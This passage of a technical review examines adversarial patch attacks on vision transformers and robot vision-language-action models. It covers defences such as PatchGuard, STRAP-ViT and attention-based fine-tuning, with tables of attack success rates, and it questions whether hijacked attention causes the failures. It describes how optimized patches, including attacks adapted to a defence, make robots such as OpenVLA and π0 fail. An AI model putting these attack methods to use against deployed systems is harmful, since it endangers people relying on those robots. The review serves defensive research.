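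*PatchGuard* derives a bound on how much an attacker must change a layer's input to produce a chosen change in its output. The bound grows with the largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix's pseudo-inverse, the matrix that reverses the mixing of tokens as far as possible. This eigenvalue is 1 if each token attends only to itself. *PatchGuard* argues that it is usually larger when attention is spread out, so the attack needs a larger change.

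This argument has two problems. First, the bound is an upper limit on the change, so a higher bound doesn't prove that the attacker needs a larger change. Second, if every token spreads its attention evenly, the attention matrix is its own pseudo-inverse, and the largest eigenvalue is again 1. By this measure, evenly spread attention is no safer than attention that each token keeps to itself.

The experiment is more convincing. *PatchGuard* adds a term to the training loss that rewards raising any attention weight below 1/n in the last layer, where n is the number of image tokens. Raising the low weights also lowers the high ones. The paper compares models with and without this term, all of them trained on attacked images. The scores are AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random anomalous image a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%:

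| Dataset | Clean, without the term | Attacked, without the term | Clean, with the term | Attacked, with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 89.3 | 60.7 | 88.1 | 71.1 |
| VisA | 90.1 | 62.9 | 88.5 | 74.3 |
| BTAD | 88.6 | 74.3 | 85.3 | 82.1 |
| BraTS2021 (brain scans) | 95.2 | 72.0 | 94.3 | 81.0 |

The term raises scores by 8 to 11 points under attack and lowers them by 1 to 3 points on clean images. Making it five times as strong removes most of the benefit and lowers the clean scores to between 74 and 83, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The robustness doesn't seem to result from testing against only one weak attack, since on MVTec AD the model scores 71.1 against 1,000 steps of PGD and 69.2 against the strongest of the other attacks the paper lists.

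These attacks change every pixel by at most 8/255, and the model detects defects or tumours instead of naming objects. The benefit could be larger or smaller for a one-token attack. If attention is spread evenly over 196 tokens, a change in one token's value reaches the output at 0.5% of its strength. Changing all 196 values in the same direction has the full effect however attention is spread. Spreading attention should therefore help more against a single attacked token, as long as attention stays spread during the attack. It may not, because an attacker with unrestricted control of one image patch can move its key much further than faint noise can.

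### Altering suspicious tokens

STRAP-ViT, the defence by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, leaves the attention formula unchanged and alters suspicious tokens before they enter the first layer. It works without retraining the model:

1. A softmax over the entries of each token turns them into a list of positive numbers p that sum to 1.
2. The defence compares this list with a reference list q, the average at the same position over clean images. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical lists and at most ln 2:

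   JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2,

   where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a list is spread.
3. It selects the K tokens with the highest scores, where K is 2, 4 or 8.
4. It alters each selected token with a random combination of three operations, in random order: limiting the token's size, shrinking and shifting it with a matrix and an offset, or passing it through a softmax.

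On ImageNet, ViT-B/16 classified 80.5% of clean images correctly without the defence and 80.1% with it. Under attack, the accuracies were:

| Attack and patch size in pixels | No defence | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch, 40×40 | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Adversarial Patch, 50×50 | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LAVAN, 40×40 | 7.4% | 79.2% |
| LAVAN, 50×50 | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA, 40×40 | 31.9% | 77.2% |
| GDPA, 50×50 | 12.9% | 76.1% |

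None of these is a one-token attack, since even the smallest patch has more than six times the area of one square. With K = 2, the altered squares cover at most 32% of a 40×40 patch, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues say their choice of K covers at least half. Other results need checking because one table lists a top-5 accuracy of 100.3%, and the first three results for RP2, a multi-patch attack, are identical to the GDPA results.

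Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence, keeps the patch's divergence below the highest value found in the clean image, and optimizes the patch to survive all three operations. They report that accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline, compared with a loss of about one to four points for the attacks in the table. They give no detailed results and don't describe how long or how thoroughly they searched, so a stronger optimizer might do better. If the defence alters only the two most suspicious tokens, an attacker could also make two squares of a large patch conspicuous as decoys and use the others for the attack. An attacker limited to one token has no square to spare for a decoy, so STRAP-ViT could be more effective against that attacker if it reliably picks out the attacked token.

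Even if altering a token reduces errors, this is weak evidence that captured attention causes them, because the alteration usually changes both the token's key and its value, as restoring a token did in DETR. One version of the size limit shortens the token without changing its direction. ViT-B normalizes tokens before attention, so shortening alone leaves the first layer's key and value almost unchanged. It still weakens the copy that the residual connection carries forward, so it could reduce errors without lowering the token's attention scores.

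### Tokens that attract attention without causing errors

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that many large vision transformers concentrate attention on a few image patches even without an attack. In DINOv2, a model trained without labels, about 2% of the output tokens have vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers mostly occur in uniform background areas and show up as bright spots on attention maps. They saw the same pattern in OpenCLIP, which learns from images and captions, and in DeiT-III.

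"Vision Transformers Need Registers" suggests that a vision transformer reuses uninformative background squares to store information about the whole image. Training the model with extra tokens, called registers, that don't represent any part of the image gives it another place to store this information. With registers, the background squares no longer drew outsized attention, but DeiT-III's ImageNet accuracy was 84.7% both with and without them, so concentrating attention on those squares had not made the model less accurate.

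As with the attention sinks in vision-language models, whether concentrated attention matters depends on what the token passes on. A head's output for query i is

o_i = A_ip · v_p + (1 − A_ip) · r_i,

where p is the token that attracts attention and r_i the weighted average of the other tokens' values. If A_ip is 0.9 and v_p is close to zero, the head mostly goes quiet, while the residual connection preserves what token i already contained. If v_p contains evidence for a wrong class, the same attention weight delivers that evidence at 90% strength.

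Outliers seem to be harmless for different reasons in different models. In OpenCLIP, the value matrix appears to shrink them to almost nothing, an explanation that *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Darcet and colleagues. In DINOv2, they carry useful information. A simple classifier given only one outlier token labels 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image and 85.6% for the class token. Outliers and registers may have slightly different roles, though. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates registers with high-level concepts and outliers more with texture and structure.

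Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer's feed-forward network consistently responded strongly at the most extreme outlier. The researchers could turn any square into an outlier by copying the activity of such neurons to it and switching that activity off elsewhere, and the class token's attention moved with the outlier.

They then tested this method against typographic attacks, in which text placed on an object makes CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, name the text instead of the object. Moving the outliers onto the text reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same rate as when the text was covered with a uniform colour. If the moved outliers attracted attention here as they did in the other tests, the attacked squares received more attention but did less harm, because the outliers no longer carried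 the text. However, the text was not an optimized patch, and an attacker who knew about the method might find pixels that still work against it.

Jiang and colleagues also show that removing such tokens is risky. When they switched off the neurons without moving their activity elsewhere, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%. Moving the outliers to one extra token left accuracy at 71.3%. A defence that limits how much attention any token can receive could interfere with this mechanism, so how much it reduces clean accuracy may depend on the model. In the DINOv2 family, Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes. The small DeiT models on which Gu and colleagues tested smoothing may therefore have had few outliers for it to disrupt.

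A harmless token that already attracts attention might make hijacking harder. If it holds 90% of a query's attention, an attacked key competes with ten times as much total weight as it would without that token, so the lead its attention score needs over the ordinary keys' scores rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. This margin is useful, but the attacker may be able to imitate the harmless token's key and attach a harmful value to it.

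## Attention drawn to a patch in robot control models

Adversarial patches still draw attention away from objects in the large models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. In one 2026 test, about 30% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the image went to the patch, compared with 1.7% for the same region without the patch. It is less clear whether this shift makes the robot fail, because one attack that rewards attention to the patch works almost as well without the reward. A picture of a second robot arm also makes the robot fail, even though a detector of unusual attention can't identify it.

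### How words and actions attend to the image

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the common design, in which one encoder turns the image into tokens, another turns the instruction into tokens, and a language model processes both together. OpenVLA, an open model, outputs each movement as a series of action tokens. Word and action tokens attend to the image tokens through queries, keys and softmax, as in a vision transformer. π0 instead starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in ten steps, using the image and the instruction at each step.

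In a robot control model, a patch can draw attention from other image tokens in the visual encoder, as in ViT or DeiT, and from word or action tokens in the language model.

### Larger patches that must keep working

All the attacks in this section perturb more than one token. Most of the patches cover about 5% of the image, roughly ten times the area of a 16×16 square. They also have to work on many frames, because the camera image changes whenever the robot moves. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the beginning of a run, and the same patch has to work on all later frames. They use the model's attention maps to choose where to place the patch, much as Patch-Fool does.

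Failure also means something different for a robot than for a classifier, which gives one answer per image. A robot acts repeatedly, and its earlier mistakes change the scenes it sees later. A small error can grow into a failed task, so a high failure rate doesn't imply that the patch captured much attention at any one moment.

### The word "bowl"

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, placed a patch over the robot's gripper in its wrist camera image. They tested it on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). The patch made π0 fail on 99.8% of the tasks it otherwise completed, while a patch of random pixels caused failure on 3.7%.

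They then measured the model's attention during one task, picking up a black bowl. Without the patch, 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the image went to the patch region. With the patch, 28 to 33% went there over the first three steps of the failed run. The region contains 9 of the 256 image tokens (3.5%), so the attention it received rose from half to eight or nine times its proportional share.

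The attacker optimized the patch to disturb the model's movements, without rewarding it for drawing attention. In this example, the patch still captured attention. Patch-Fool's ablation had not settled whether an attack without an attention term could do so.

The measurement covers only one word in one task, though, and about 70% of that word's attention to the image still goes outside the patch. The figures are averages over layers and heads, which could hide a few heads that attend only to the patch. Tae and Lee give no figure for a random patch, so some of the increase might come from any conspicuous object on the gripper. The clean and attacked runs also diverge once the robot starts to move, so their images then differ in more than the patch.

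The way the robot fails suggests that the patch does more than draw attention away from the object. In five recorded runs, π0 closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, when it normally does so at about step 46. The arm kept moving, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm. A robot that had only lost track of the object might reach for the wrong place. Closing the gripper so early looks more like a reaction to information that the patch passes on through its values, although Tae and Lee didn't test this.

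The attack also has a sharp threshold. When the attacker could change each colour value by at most 5% of its range, the patch caused at most 8.2% of the tasks to fail. At 10%, it caused 97% to fail. The softmax could produce such a jump because it responds unevenly to how far one key's score exceeds the others. Tae and Lee instead attribute the jump to errors that grow as π0 refines a movement. Measuring attention on both sides of the threshold would help decide between these explanations.

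### Rewarding attention to the patch

The attention term in *When Robots Obey the Patch* compares how the instruction's words distribute their attention with and without the patch, using only the words that attend most to the image in the clean scene. It rewards attention that the patch adds to its own region and penalizes attention added elsewhere. Because only the change counts, attention that the region already received in the clean scene does not add to the reward.

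The researchers optimized the patch on OpenVLA and tested it on OpenVLA-oft, a version fine-tuned in a different way. The table gives the robot's success rate in percent, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 97.00 |
| Full attack | 69 | 74 | 76 | 27 | 61.50 |
| Without the attention term | 68 | 67 | 77 | 38 | 62.50 |
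| Without the feature objective | 90 | 86 | 94 | 73 | 85.75 |

Removing the attention term raises average success by one point, or four runs out of 400. The term seems to strengthen the attack on Long and weaken it on Object, but with 100 runs per suite both differences could be due to chance. Most of the damage comes from the feature objective, which pushes the encoded image away from its clean version.

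Captured attention could still be harmful. The feature objective may shift attention by itself, leaving little for the extra attention term to add. The attacker also optimized the patch to attract attention in one model but tested it on another, where it may not attract the same queries.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, found a clearer effect. Their attack on OpenVLA optimizes a patch to draw attention from the action tokens, disturb the image features, and disrupt the match between those features and the instruction. Optimizing only for attention raised the failure rate, as did optimizing only for the other two aims, and combining all three raised it most. They plotted this comparison without giving the values, so the size of the attention effect is hard to state.

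The attention-only patch is better evidence for hijacking than the ablation in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, because the attacker did not optimize it for wrong movements or distorted features. But pixels that produce a key that attracts attention may also produce an unusual value vector.

The full attack made OpenVLA fail every time. The table gives failure rates in percent, with the results of the defence that the same paper proposes in the last column:

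| Suite | No patch | Random patch | Full attack | Full attack, defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.2 | 35.8 | 100 | 17.0 |
| Object | 11.6 | 44.6 | 100 | 14.2 |
| Goal | 20.8 | 42.0 | 100 | 26.5 |
| Long | 46.2 | 75.6 | 100 | 56.8 |
| Average | 23.2 | 49.5 | 100 | 28.6 |

The results on OpenVLA don't isolate the effect of the attention term, because the new attack and EDPA, an earlier attack without such a term, both caused 100% failure. On OpenVLA-oft, average failure was 64.8% under EDPA and 97.7% under the new attack, and on π0 it was 46.1% and 62.6%. Both attacks disturb the image features and their match with the instruction, so the attention term may explain much of the gap. But they define these disturbances differently, so comparing them is a weaker test than removing the attention term from the new attack.

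Random patches raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by 26 points in these tests, far more than in other studies. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, random noise lowered OpenVLA's average success only from 76.5% to 71.7%. In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured 68.8% success without a patch and 67.9% with a grey square. An optimized patch reduced success to zero, but success was 69.6% when the patch's pixels were shuffled.

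Patch placement probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put patches anywhere in the image, so they can cover the gripper or the object, while the other two studies avoid covering objects. Some of the failures Zhang and colleagues report may therefore come from the patch hiding part of the scene.

### Does correcting attention show the cause?

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that retrains only the visual encoder. One term in the training loss pushes the encoder to represent a patched image so that the action tokens distribute their attention as they would on the clean image. Two other terms keep the image features and the relations between them close to their values on the clean image.

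The defence cuts the average failure rate under attack from 100% to 28.6%, even when the attacker optimizes a new patch against the retrained model. This prevents about 93% of the failures the attack adds. The failure rate without a patch hardly changes, at 23.5%. On a real robot arm, a printed patch lowered the average success rate from 72% to 23%, and the defence brought it back to 65%.

The attention term seems to be the most important part of the defence. On the Spatial suite, failure under attack is 17.0% with the full defence and 87.5% without the attention term. With only the attention term, failure under attack is 54.4%, and failure on clean images rises from 14.2% to 34.7%.

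Zhang and colleagues conclude that hijacked attention causes the failures, but their ablation doesn't isolate attention as the cause. The retrained encoder can change the language model's attention weights only by producing different image tokens, which changes the values along with the keys. Training for normal attention may therefore also have made the patch's values less harmful. As with the token replacement in DETR, the repair restores performance without separating the effect of attention from the effect of the values.

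*RECLAIM* has the same limitation. It uses OpenVLA's attention to find the patch, then blurs, covers or fills in the suspicious pixels. The success rate rises from 0% to 52.9%, and attention to the patch falls by 81% when the defence intervenes. But editing the pixels also removes whatever information the patch carried, so the recovery doesn't show that attention to the patch caused the failures.

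*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a more direct defence that leaves the pixels unchanged. It compares where the robot should appear, according to its joint sensors, with where it appears in the encoded image. If the two positions disagree, the defence identifies the image tokens most responsible and stops all tokens in the visual encoder from attending to them. On the Spatial suite, it raises OpenVLA's success rate under eight attacks from 0–6% to 58–69%, compared with 78% without an attack or defence.

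Of these studies, this one comes closest to a causal test, and it supports the idea that attention inside the encoder helps the attack. It can't show that the patch had to attract unusually high attention, because blocking a token also removes its value. Blocking it would weaken the attack even if the token had passed on a harmful value at an ordinary attention weight.

The blocked tokens also still reach the language model, where words and actions can attend to them. If the robot recovers anyway, that attention may not be enough to cause failure. But blocking probably also changes the patch's own tokens, because they can no longer attend to one another, and this may make them draw less attention or do less harm in the language model.

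### A picture of a second robot arm

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, that the patches corrupt the model's perception of the robot itself. In their example of UADA, an attack that pushes the predicted movements away from the correct ones, the patch's tokens come to resemble those of a robot arm, while tokens elsewhere in the image hardly change. If those other tokens had taken in much information from the patch, they should have changed too. In another attack, the features of the real robot fade and tokens change across the whole image, which fits hijacking inside the encoder better than the UADA example does.

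To test the idea, they added a picture of a second robot arm to the scene. OpenVLA's success on the Spatial suite fell from 78% to 6%. They also tried ARMOR, a defence designed to detect unusual attention patterns in vision transformers. Across the four suites, it separated scenes with optimized patches from clean ones with an average AUROC of 83% to 96%. For the second arm, the average was 51%, about the same as guessing. ARMOR measures attention only indirectly, but the result suggests that a misleading object can make the model fail without the concentrated attention that ARMOR is designed to detect.

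In a further test, the attacker had to keep the features of the real robot intact. As this constraint became stricter, the attack weakened until it did about as much damage as random noise. This result fits the explanation based on the robot's appearance, but it doesn't rule out hijacking. The constraint also limits how much the robot's tokens can take in from the patch, so it may have prevented hijacking too.

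Other work suggests ways to separate these explanations. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) finds an internal feature of a robot model associated with the presence of a patch, and suppresses that feature instead of changing attention. *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks chosen routes, such as attention from actions to the image, to test which ones the model needs to produce movements. Researchers could combine the two approaches on attacked images by holding attention from words and actions to the patch at its clean level, leaving the patch's values unchanged, and running the task again. If the robot still failed, the extra attention in the language model would not be necessary for the failure.
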